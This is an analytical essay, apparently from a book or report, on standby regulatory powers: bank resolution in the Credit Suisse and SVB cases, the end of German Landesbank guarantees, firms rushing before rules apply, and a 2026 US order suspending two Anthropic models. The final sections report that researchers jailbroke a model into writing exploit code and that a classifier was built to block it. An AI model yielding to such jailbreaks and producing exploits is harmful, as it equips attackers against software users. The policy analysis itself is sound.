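These cases mostly involved one troubled bank or one small country. Beck, Radev and Schnabel (2020), in *Bank Resolution Regimes and Systemic Risk*, studied what happens when a shock hits the whole financial system. They scored 22 countries on how complete their resolution laws were between 2000 and 2015, giving one point for each of 22 features. Carletti (2019), discussing an earlier draft under the same title, lists what earned the points, including up to eight for the authority's powers, four for its tools and three for its bail-in framework.

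The economists then measured how much each of 760 banks contributed to the risk of the whole system. For each bank, they compared how much the system would lose on a very bad day if that bank were in distress and if it were in its ordinary state. On average, a bank's distress increased the system's potential daily loss by 2.35 percentage points.

This measure rose more in countries with fuller resolution laws after bad shocks, such as Lehman's bankruptcy, and fell more in those countries after good ones, such as the European Central Bank's promise in 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. In the turmoil after Greece's bailout in 2010, systemic risk rose by 0.63 percentage points on average, and by about 0.22 more in a country with Korea's score of 12 than in one with Spain's score of 8. The bail-in framework and the authority's powers and tools mattered most. Beck and colleagues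 found no such amplification when the bad news concerned a single bank.

A plausible reason is that creditors who see one bank's bondholders take losses in a panic will try to pull their money out of other banks. But most of these shocks happened before countries had bail-in laws, so the evidence about bail-in itself is limited. Countries that expect trouble may also write more comprehensive laws, although the result held after an attempt to adjust for this.

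The study does not test whether resolution laws make banks more careful beforehand, a benefit that could outweigh the harm in a crisis. It notes that the benefit and the harm are connected, because creditors may not believe a bail-in will happen if it would spread panic.

### Credit Suisse

Switzerland is outside the EU, but it had its own bail-in law and a plan for Credit Suisse, a G-SIB whose customers had been withdrawing money since the previous autumn. The plan resembled the FDIC's single point of entry. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, would have wiped out the shareholders and the riskiest bonds, converted more than CHF 50 billion of other bonds into shares, and kept the bank open under new management.

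On Sunday 19 March 2023 the government announced that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would buy Credit Suisse for about CHF 3 billion in shares. The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion in emergency loans, half of them with a federal guarantee. The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses on some Credit Suisse assets, and it used an emergency decree to complete the merger without a shareholder vote. FINMA also ordered Credit Suisse to write off about CHF 16 billion of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a risky kind of debt that a bank can cancel or convert into shares in a crisis.

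Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, said that using the resolution plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Thomas Jordan, then head of the central bank, said that resolution could work in normal circumstances, but that markets were extremely fragile and using it then would have set off a larger crisis. Zhang predicts similar hesitation over using the OLA, though the Swiss plan had been through years of preparation.

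The plan was also poorly suited to the problem. A bail-in gives a bank more capital, but Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. Its customers were leaving because they had lost confidence in it, and nobody could know whether announcing a resolution on Sunday night would make them stay on Monday. Converting bonds held by American investors into shares raised difficult questions under US securities law. Credit Suisse also had a buyer, which a failing bank of that size usually lacks.

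The Financial Stability Board reviewed the episode in October 2023 and concluded that the international approach to resolution was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the merger. This is a fair defence of the preparation, but it does little to make the threat of resolution credible. Creditors want to know what officials will do, and the officials who knew the plan best rejected it the first time a G-SIB needed it.

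*Twelve years after the financial crisis*, a critique of the board's earlier evaluation of too-big-to-fail reforms, argued before Credit Suisse failed that resolving such banks was still not viable because bail-in and single point of entry lacked political acceptance. The events of March 2023 fit that argument well, but they also fit the simpler explanation that officials chose a merger because one was available. We can't infer from that choice what they would have done if UBS had refused.

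### Silicon Valley Bank

The US authorities had faced a faster run nine days earlier. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March and the FDIC took over. The FDIC told depositors they could have their insured money by Monday and part of the rest within a week.

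By Sunday evening the government had changed course and announced that all depositors at SVB and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed, could withdraw all their money on Monday. The Federal Reserve also began lending to other banks on unusually generous terms.

The OLA doesn't apply to insured banks, which the FDIC could already close, so it is a little unfair to count this as a failure to use the OLA, as critics sometimes do. The authorities could have considered using it for SVB's parent company, but the parent's failure was not what threatened other banks, and the parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy the following week.

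The government set aside the FDIC's normal procedure that weekend. Since 1991 the law has required the FDIC to resolve a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least. Often that means selling the bank with all its deposits to another bank, but if no such buyer comes forward, uninsured depositors can bear some of the losses. The law allows an exception when the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and using it requires almost the same three approvals as the OLA. By invoking this exception, the government did use a standby power, but one that protects creditors.

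The agencies said taxpayers would bear no losses and shareholders and some unsecured creditors would get no protection. That morning Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, had said the government would not bail out banks' owners and investors as it had in 2008, but that she was concerned about depositors. The FDIC later estimated that SVB's failure cost its deposit insurance fund about $20 billion, and it charged other banks, mostly large ones, for the part that came from protecting uninsured deposits.

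Officials feared that businesses with uninsured deposits at other banks would withdraw them on Monday morning. That fear was reasonable, since Signature had just suffered a run. But uninsured depositors are the people whose caution is supposed to restrain a bank like SVB, and the government protected them from losses because there were so many of them.

### What creditors could conclude

Shareholders lost heavily in both countries. Credit Suisse's shares were worth about CHF 7.4 billion on the Friday before the merger, already a small fraction of their former value, and shareholders received CHF 3 billion. SVB's parent company went bankrupt. If shareholders drive a bank's risk-taking, the rescues arguably left most of the deterrent in place.

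The outcome was more confusing for creditors. Holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds lost everything, although shareholders, who normally lose everything first, kept something. Holders of the other bonds the bank had issued to absorb losses in a resolution lost nothing. Investors had clearly thought a bail-in of those bonds was possible, because the bonds traded well below face value before the weekend and jumped on Monday after they were spared.

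AT1 bonds at other European banks fell sharply the same morning. EU and British authorities quickly said that in their jurisdictions shareholders would take losses before AT1 holders, and the market recovered over the following months. In November 2023 UBS sold $3.5 billion of new AT1 bonds, and investors ordered about ten times that amount. The bonds paid a high interest rate, 9.25%, and UBS planned to offer investors better terms by making the bonds convertible into shares in a crisis instead of cancelling them.

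In the days after SVB failed, deposits in the United States moved from smaller banks to the largest ones. We would expect this if depositors thought the largest banks were safer, more likely to be rescued, or both. Yellen told senators that week that uninsured depositors at other banks would be protected only if their losses threatened the wider system. Five days later she told a bankers' conference that runs at smaller banks could justify similar help. A depositor who heard both statements would probably have thought a rescue more likely after the second.

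There is less evidence about how bailout expectations changed over the longer term. The partial recovery Falasconi finds at US banks started after 2013, so SVB can't fully explain it. Giuliana's results suggest that belief in bail-ins should have weakened among senior creditors after March 2023, because officials had again spared people whom the rules exposed to losses. It should have strengthened among AT1 holders. If both happened, an average across all creditors would hide most of the change.

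As Lacker had feared, the protected groups were also the ones that could do the most damage by withdrawing their money quickly. Protecting them gives banks a reason to fund themselves with deposits and short-term loans rather than bonds whose holders would bear the losses.

### The bondholders' case and the Swiss reforms

Thousands of AT1 holders sued in Switzerland. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA had no legal basis for the write-off. The court found that the conditions for cancelling the bonds had not been met, because Credit Suisse still satisfied its capital requirements, and that the emergency decree was not an adequate substitute. It did not decide whether the investors would get their money back, and FINMA said it would appeal to the country's highest court. If the ruling stands, the authorities had no right to impose the largest loss that creditors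 took in March 2023.

The government has mainly responded by demanding more capital in advance. Its original plan would have required UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with core capital, which is money from shareholders and retained profits. The current figure is 45%, according to Swissinfo's *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*.

Suppose a Swiss parent bank owns a foreign subsidiary worth $100 billion, and the subsidiary loses half its value. If the parent has backed it with $45 billion of core capital, the loss uses up all of that and another $5 billion from the rest of the bank. If the parent has backed it with $90 billion, $40 billion is left, and the parent could sell the subsidiary at a bad price in a crisis without endangering itself.

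On 23 September 2026 the upper house of the Swiss parliament voted 29–16 to require 90% backing in core capital. Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate votes for 90% CET1 capital backing for UBS* reports that UBS and several business associations preferred a version that required 50% in core capital and allowed AT1 bonds for the rest. That version would have been cheaper for UBS, and it would have relied more on AT1 bonds, whose write-off the Swiss courts were still examining.

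UBS estimated that it would need about $16 billion in additional capital, according to Anews' *Swiss upper house backs tougher capital requirements for UBS* (2026), while Swissinfo gives about $15 billion. The bank said the decision was no compromise and did not address the root causes of Credit Suisse's collapse. It can afford the change, since it made $7.8 billion in 2025 and $5.8 billion in the first half of 2026. It is mainly worried about competitiveness and what shareholders will think.

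The complaint about root causes is partly right, because Credit Suisse met its capital requirements on paper until the end and still failed in a run. But a capital requirement has the advantage that UBS would have to hold the capital whatever its creditors expected. The next Swiss rescue would also be harder to arrange, because UBS's balance sheet is larger than the country's annual output and no other big Swiss bank is left to buy it.

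In November 2026 the lower house's economic committee also backed 90%, as *Lex UBS* (2026) reports, and UBS shares fell slightly. The full lower house could take up the bill in December at the earliest, but a final decision was more likely in 2027. A referendum could follow, and UBS might not have to comply for several years.

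## German state banks and other cases of rushing before a rule takes effect

UBS might have several years before it has to meet the new Swiss capital rules. Germany's state banks had four years' notice of a rule change. In July 2001 Germany and the European Commission agreed to end the guarantees that protected these banks' creditors, but the banks could go on issuing guaranteed debt until July 2005. They borrowed heavily, lent to weaker companies and backed mortgage securities, and several needed rescuing in the financial crisis. Germany's local savings banks lost the same guarantees on the same day, but the best evidence suggests that they became more careful. A firm's response seems to depend on whether it can acquire something valuable before the deadline and keep it afterwards.

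### What the agreement allowed

The Landesbanken are regional banks that lend mainly to companies and raise much of their money on the bond market. In 2001 there were eleven, and each belonged to at least one of Germany's federal states and to the savings banks in its region. Their owners gave them two guarantees. The maintenance obligation (*Anstaltslast*) required the owners to provide enough capital for the bank to keep operating. Guarantor liability (*Gewährträgerhaftung*) required them to repay the bank's creditors if the bank could not, so anyone who bought a Landesbank's bonds was in effect lending to a German state.

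Deutsche Bank, Commerzbank and other private banks complained to the European Commission in 1999 that the state banks' government guarantees were unfair competition, according to DW. The dispute ended in a compromise on 17 July 2001, much sooner than expected, Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014) report in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*. Because of that surprise, the date is more useful to researchers than the signing of Dodd-Frank, which had been expected for a year.

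The text of the understanding, published by the Landesbank of Baden-Württemberg (LBBW, 2001), treats debt differently depending on when the bank took it on.

| Date of the debt | Does guarantor liability cover it? |
|---|---|
| Up to 18 July 2001 | Yes, until it matures |
| 19 July 2001 to 18 July 2005 | Only if it matures by 31 December 2015 |
| After 18 July 2005 | No |

The middle row shows a delay combined with grandfathering, which exempts whatever existed before a new rule took effect. The delay was meant to give the Landesbanken time to adapt, but a bank could also sell a ten-year bond on the last day of the window and keep the benefit of the old rules until July 2015.

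### Why it paid to borrow early

Suppose investors will lend to a Landesbank for ten years at 4.0% with the guarantee and at 4.4% without it (these numbers are invented). The bank expects to need €1 billion in July 2006. If it waits until then to borrow, it will pay €44 million a year in interest. If it borrows in July 2005 instead, it will pay €40 million a year, and it can hold the money in safe securities yielding 3.9% for the first twelve months. Those would bring in €39 million, so borrowing early costs the bank €1 million in the first year. It then saves €4 million a year for nine years, which leaves it €35 million better off overall.

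The rating agency Fitch estimated in 2006 that holding this spare cash cost the Landesbanken between 0.5% and 8% of their net income. It thought most of them more than made up for this by having to issue less of the more expensive, unguaranteed debt later.

Banks that expected a bigger drop in their credit rating had more to gain from borrowing during the window. Fischer and colleagues compared each bank's rating before the guarantees ended with its first rating afterwards and found drops of two to six notches. They also compared how much unsecured debt each bank sold during the window with how much it had sold in the two years before July 2001. SachsenLB sold 15.8 times as much, and BayernLB, whose rating fell six notches, sold 14.0 times as much. HSH Nordbank and NordLB, whose ratings fell by two or three notches, sold 8.9 and 7.3 times as much.

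These multiples compare four years of borrowing with two, so they overstate the change. Annual borrowing was still about eight times its earlier level at SachsenLB and almost four times at NordLB. Across the eight banks in the study, the correlation between the size of the downgrade and the growth in borrowing was 0.83.

The timing is even better evidence of a rush. Borrowing began to climb in the second half of 2002 and peaked in the first half of 2005, when the Landesbanken sold more than twice as much debt as in any earlier half-year. Once they could no longer issue guaranteed debt, sales fell almost to their level before the agreement. *German Landesbanks in the post-guarantee reality* (Senkarcin, 2021) reports that the last €120 billion of guaranteed debt was due to mature at the end of 2015, the latest date the rules allowed.

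### Where the money went

Senkarcin argues that the Landesbanken spent the money they had borrowed in advance on acquisitions, mortgage derivatives and risky loans, and put off finding a business that could survive without the guarantees. A bank that only wanted to borrow in advance would have kept the money in safe securities until it needed it.

The evidence on loans is the most detailed. Fischer and colleagues studied 1,578 loans, nearly all made jointly by several banks, to German companies between 1997 and 2008. A Landesbank was among the lead lenders in 412 of them. The researchers scored each borrower on its profits, sales, retained earnings and working capital relative to its assets. Economists also call this score a Z-score, but it measures a company's financial health, unlike the bank z-score in Ignatowski and Korte's study. The table shows how borrowers compared with the average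 German company and how much interest they paid above a benchmark rate.

| | Before July 2001 | After July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower's score, Landesbank loans | −0.10 | −0.63 |
| Borrower's score, other banks' loans | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Interest margin, Landesbank loans | 117 basis points | 116 basis points |
| Interest margin, other banks' loans | 117 basis points | 169 basis points |

The Landesbanken's borrowers became less creditworthy, while other banks' borrowers stayed about the same. Other banks also raised their loan prices by about half, but the Landesbanken did not, even though their lending had become riskier. Adjusting for the type of loan and borrower changes the size of these gaps but doesn't remove them.

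The loans also turned out worse. Four years after a loan, the average score of the Landesbanken's borrowers had dropped from −0.63 to −1.04, compared with a drop from −0.24 to −0.34 at other banks. Companies that moved from another lender to a Landesbank after July 2001 were weaker than those that stayed. The Landesbanken's share of the loans they led rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to other lead banks, so they weren't passing the risk on.

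Germany's recession in 2002 and 2003 may explain some of this, because a public bank that is supposed to support its region might keep lending on easy terms while private banks pull back. The sample also contains only 70 Landesbank loans from before the agreement. But the pattern is stronger at the four Landesbanken that faced the biggest downgrades. They lowered their average margin from 123 to 101 basis points, while the others raised theirs from 110 to 139. All the Landesbanken had public owners and went through the same recession, so neither factor can easily explain the difference.

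The other big risk was harder to see because the Landesbanken kept it off their balance sheets. They sponsored conduits, separate companies that bought long-term assets, such as securities backed by mortgages, with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time. Investors lent to a conduit because its sponsor promised to provide the money if they stopped lending. SachsenLB set up one such conduit, Ormond Quay, in 2004. By July 2007 Ormond Quay held about $11.4 billion of assets, 79% of them in residential and commercial mortgages, and its own capital was 0.3% of its assets.

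At the end of 2006, the Landesbanken had €97 billion of exposure to such vehicles. WestLB accounted for €34 billion, SachsenLB for €25 billion and BayernLB for €16 billion. SachsenLB was a small bank, and its €25 billion equalled 37% of its total assets.

### How much the delay was to blame

In August 2007 investors stopped renewing their loans to Ormond Quay. SachsenLB could not honour its promise, other public banks arranged an emergency credit line of €17.3 billion, and LBBW took SachsenLB over. In December 2008 Germany notified the European Commission of measures to support BayernLB, which received €10 billion of capital from Bavaria (*Commission Decision (EU) 2015/657*, 2013). LBBW got €5 billion from its owners and HSH Nordbank got €3 billion from its own. WestLB was eventually wound down.

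Senkarcin probably overstates the role of the transition period in calling it the root of the Landesbanken's vulnerability to the crisis. Landesbanken already sponsored 6.0% of the world market in this kind of short-term paper in 2000, before the agreement. By 2006 their share had risen to 8.4%, or $84 billion. If they had only grown with the market, they would have reached about $61 billion, so the transition period can account for at most about $23 billion, unless it also kept them from shrinking. IKB, a German bank outside the Landesbank group and the first to need a bailout in 2007, had conduit exposure of 18.6 times its equity, compared with 7.4 times for SachsenLB, a Landesbank.

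No one has traced the borrowed money into particular assets, either. The conduits mostly funded themselves, and the guaranteed bonds mattered to them indirectly, by making the bank's promise of support look solid. When Fischer and colleagues added the Landesbanken's cash holdings to their analysis of loans, cash did not explain the extra risk. Their results also held when they left out the first half of 2005, when most of the new money arrived.

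They prefer an explanation based on what the banks stood to lose. A bank that can borrow cheaply indefinitely has valuable future profits, and its managers have a reason not to risk losing them. The agreement immediately reduced the value of the Landesbanken's future profits, which economists call franchise value. Ending the guarantees should also have made creditors more watchful, but they had no reason to be until the banks had to sell unguaranteed debt four years later.

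In practice, the discipline that the reform was meant to bring took more than four years to arrive. Euromoney reported after the guarantees ended that most Landesbanken had borrowed so much in advance that they had not yet needed to raise money on the strength of their own ratings. Fischer and colleagues find that the unusually cheap lending continued after July 2005.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. Senkarcin would have let each bank issue guaranteed debt only up to the amount of its unsecured debt maturing that year. A bank with €10 billion maturing could have replaced that debt but not added to it. This would have stopped the stockpiling and seems clearly better than what Germany did, but it would not have restored the banks' lost profits. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should avoid long transitions. They could not test a short one, because every Landesbank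 got the same four years. A bank that lost its guarantee at a month's notice might also have had trouble funding itself.

Even after the guarantees were removed, creditors still seem to have expected a state to support its bank. Senkarcin finds that investors demanded higher yields on unguaranteed bonds, but lower yields from Landesbanken with large state ownership than from those without it. The states did rescue their banks in 2008 and 2009.

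### The savings banks that became safer

Savings banks lost the same guarantees under the same timetable. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, studied 452 of these banks using the accounts of 87,702 business customers from 1996 to 2006. After 2001 the average borrower's financial score was 7.5% higher, meaning a safer borrower. The average loan was about €100,000 (17%) smaller, and borrowers paid 46 basis points more in interest despite being safer.

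The savings banks that had the riskiest customers beforehand changed the most, as would be expected if the guarantee had encouraged them to take risks. Their borrowers' average score rose by 0.29, compared with 0.08 at the safer savings banks.

Gropp and colleagues also compared savings banks with 877 other German banks using the bank z-score, where higher means safer. After conversion from logarithms, the savings banks' scores rose by about 65%, while the other banks' scores fell by almost half. The other banks began much safer, however, and the two groups ended up at about the same level, so some of the difference between these changes may come from whatever made the other banks' earnings less steady after 2000.

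The two kinds of bank reacted in opposite ways to the same pending reform. The dates don't support the conclusion that the reform increased risk while it was pending and reduced it once it was in force, because most of the "after" period in the savings bank study falls inside the same four-year window. Gropp and colleagues found that savings banks had already become safer in 2001–2003. They became safer still in 2004–2006, but that further improvement may have had another cause, since the savings banks' mutual support fund had announced in December 2003 that riskier members would have to pay more into it.

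The most likely reason is how the savings banks raised money. They got about 60% of their funding from customers' deposits, which had separate protection, and they lent only in their own districts. They could not easily raise billions in the bond market and had few places to put the money. After 2001 they relied more on deposits and cut other debt from about 36% of assets to 32%. A Landesbank could prepare for the loss of its guarantee in 2005 by borrowing beforehand, but a savings bank mostly had to become creditworthy without one.

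Gropp and colleagues attribute part of the change to creditors, because yields on savings banks' bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points above government bonds around the announcement, while other banks' yields hardly moved. The rise is a little puzzling, because these bonds were already trading and the agreement protected existing debt until it matured. Investors might have worried about being paid late, now that the owners no longer had to keep the banks running, but a six-basis-point rise on debt that was still guaranteed is weak evidence that creditors had begun to discipline the savings banks.

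Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, reach the opposite conclusion about savings banks. They find that the Landesbanken passed their higher funding costs on to the savings banks through the public banking network, which reduced the savings banks' expected profits and led them to take more risk. Both findings could be partly right if savings banks became safer on average while those tied to the hardest-hit Landesbanken improved less or got worse. The detailed customer data make the average improvement hard to dismiss, but franchise value seems to have mattered for savings banks too.

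### Timber, trucks and chips

Firms in other industries also act before a restriction applies to them. The US Endangered Species Act limits logging on private land where a protected species lives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so a landowner with aging pines near a colony risks losing the right to cut them. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael's *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003) examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners with woodpeckers nearby were more likely to harvest, and they cut their trees younger. A single colony could cost an owner up to $200,000 in lost timber.

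This case is closer to a standby power than the others, because the law had been in force since 1973 but applied to a piece of land only once it was triggered there. Landowners couldn't change the law, but they could prevent the trigger on their own land. In doing so they destroyed the habitat the law was supposed to protect, and old pines take decades to grow back.

Truck buyers knew in advance that from January 2007 new US diesel engines would have to meet much stricter pollution limits, which made new trucks more expensive and raised doubts about their reliability. Trucks with older engines could stay on the road. Sales of the heaviest trucks reached about 284,000 in 2006 and fell to about 151,000 in 2007. Some of that fall came from the housing slump, which reduced freight, but *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, by Katherine Rittenhouse and Matthew Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), also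 finds a jump in sales just before the standard took effect and a drop just after.

Most of these buyers would have bought a truck soon anyway, so the rush mainly delayed cleaner air. The Landesbanken's rush did more harm because they borrowed money they had no good use for and then had to find a use for it.

Chinese buyers of AI chips did not know when export rules would tighten. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia began selling Chinese customers slower versions that stayed within the limits. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered $5 billion of these slower chips, partly because they feared tighter rules. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 chips due that year, and the other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024. The companies also had a reason to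 buy that was unrelated to the rules, since large technology companies in general wanted chips after the success of ChatGPT.

The US government announced the tighter rules on 17 October 2023 with 30 days' notice, but within a week it told Nvidia that they applied to its chips immediately. The Chinese companies could keep the chips they had received, but Nvidia could no longer fill the orders for 2024 without a licence. Much the same happened in 2025, when Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of another Nvidia chip, the H20, in the first three months, according to *The Information*. In April the government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

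### What makes rushing pay

A long delay before a rule takes effect gives firms time to act. The Landesbanken had four years and were most active in the last six months. The chip buyers thought they had until 2024, but the government cut the notice period to days, which stopped the remaining deliveries. However, short notice also leaves firms that meant to comply with no time to prepare.

Grandfathering gives firms a reason to expand before a rule takes effect. Without it, they gain little by expanding during the delay, because they have to comply in the end. If Germany had ended the guarantee on all debt in July 2005, including bonds sold a month earlier, investors would have charged more for the years without a guarantee, and the banks would have had little reason to hurry. The exemption was also long compared with the delay, since four years of borrowing could bring up to fourteen years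 of cheap funding. Truck owners likewise kept their exemption for as long as the truck lasted.

Some assets acquired before a rule takes effect need no legal exemption, because the government can't recover them or undo what was done. A regulator can't restore felled trees, and an American licensing office can't retrieve a chip from a Chinese data centre. In such cases, a government can't keep a promise to exempt nothing.

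### The EU AI Act's 2025 deadline

The EU's AI Act has both a delay and an exemption. It entered into force in August 2024, but its rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, only applied from 2 August 2025. Developers that put a model on the EU market before that date got until 2 August 2027 to comply. So a company with a model almost ready in July 2025 could gain two years by releasing it before the rules applied.

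There seems to be no evidence that any company rushed out a model to get the two-year exemption. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but developers were releasing new models every few weeks that year, so some were bound to come out just before the deadline. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model of the year, on 7 August and missed the exemption by five days. If OpenAI had cared about the exemption, it would presumably have launched earlier. This is only one launch, and a proper test would compare the number of releases just before the deadline with the number in other months, and releases in Europe with releases elsewhere.

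It isn't surprising if no developer hurried to release a model before the rules applied. The rules mostly required documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, with safety duties for the most powerful models. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, and several of the largest developers had already signed a voluntary code that committed them to much the same things. AI models also go out of date much faster than trucks, so few people would still be using a July 2025 model by August 2027.

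However, the exemption could also cover later updates. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a developer's later work as part of the same model if it builds on the same large initial training run. A company might therefore argue that an update released in 2026 still has until 2027 to comply.

A power to halt models would threaten developers with much more than paperwork, so their calm in 2025 is weak evidence of how they would behave before such a law. Releasing a model early would help them only if the law exempted existing models or if nobody could recall the released model. A government can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but the order would not stop copies that others have made from published weights, the numbers needed to run the model.

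## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the pauses that followed

In June 2026 the US government came close to halting a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time. An order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to switch off its two newest models for nearly three weeks. Between July and September, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI also paused some of their own work without any public order. The threat of another order may have contributed, but the companies' security failures explain the pauses better. The June order had a clearer effect on how the two companies released new models.

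### Nearly three weeks offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against this use and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive work.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Customers could still use its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

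Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on general sale the next day.

The order suspended access to two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, though it barred foreign employees from the company's best models, which probably hindered its research. A power to stop training would go further, and the government has not tried one.

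### An export rule used as a halt power

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but never one that covered every foreigner. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the Anthropic letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

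The order's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to all foreign nationals and named no military use. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Both provisions concern exports, and it is not clear that answering a person's question through Fable 5 is an export. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rules require a "release" of the technology, and Fable 5 users see only answers, not the weights or code. The department had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

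The government's best reply is that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained about this. The essay answers that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the export rules do not treat handing over the program as a release.

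A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, making similar arguments. Anthropic objected publicly but complied, and the government lifted the controls a week after the suit began.

Using the OLA requires three authorities to agree, whereas the June 2026 order came from one department, in a letter that gave no specific details of its concern. No developer knew that the export rules could be used this way, so the power can't have changed developers' behaviour before then.

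### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted because of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials about this.

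Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked, but argued that it was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the exploit could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic said that holding every developer to this standard would essentially halt all new releases.

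This is a strong argument if the tests are accurate, but Anthropic ran them itself, and the government has not published its evidence. Officials may also have worried more about what the next jailbreak would expose than about this exploit. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, so even a small flaw in them could reasonably alarm someone who did not know how much of those abilities it exposed.

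Other observers suspected a political motive and saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic, Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

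The speed of the reversal counts somewhat against this. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of scaring people to capture its regulators, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). Officials also intervened in OpenAI's next release two weeks later, so Anthropic was not their only concern.

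The motive matters for deterrence because the threat of a halt encourages care only if careful developers are less likely to be halted. Suppose a halt would cost a developer $1 billion. If good safeguards cut the chance of a halt from 10% to 2%, they save the developer $80 million on average. If officials act on politics or on flaws that every model has, good safeguards might cut the chance only to 9%, which would save $10 million on average.

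The order might even have encouraged developers to say less about their models' dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus commented that a company that calls its product a munition will eventually find a government that agrees. Anthropic did not react this way. When Fable 5 returned, the company launched a program inviting outside researchers to report new jailbreaks.

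### What Anthropic agreed to

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

It also made promises about future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for later models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

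1. Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
2. Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

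Anthropic had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. An executive order of 2 June had also told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early access to powerful models, so Anthropic might have agreed to much of the list anyway.

In his letter, Lutnick also reserved the Commerce Department's right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. After 30 June, Anthropic was therefore subject to something like a standby power, though its trigger was vague and its legal basis doubtful.

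The episode resembles the living-will dispute with Wells Fargo more than a bank resolution, because Anthropic could survive the restriction and end it by fixing a particular fault. The restriction was tolerable partly because customers could switch to older Claude models. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify in advance which of their systems relied on the suspended models and what could replace them. If customers do this, another halt would disrupt them less, which would make it easier for officials to order one.

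### OpenAI's limited release

Anthropic's best models were offline when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the government its plans and, on 26 June, gave access only to a small group of customers. A company that feared a halt of its own might instead have hurried to sell the model while it could. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied customers' names and the government gave feedback on them. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg described the government as approving access customer by customer.

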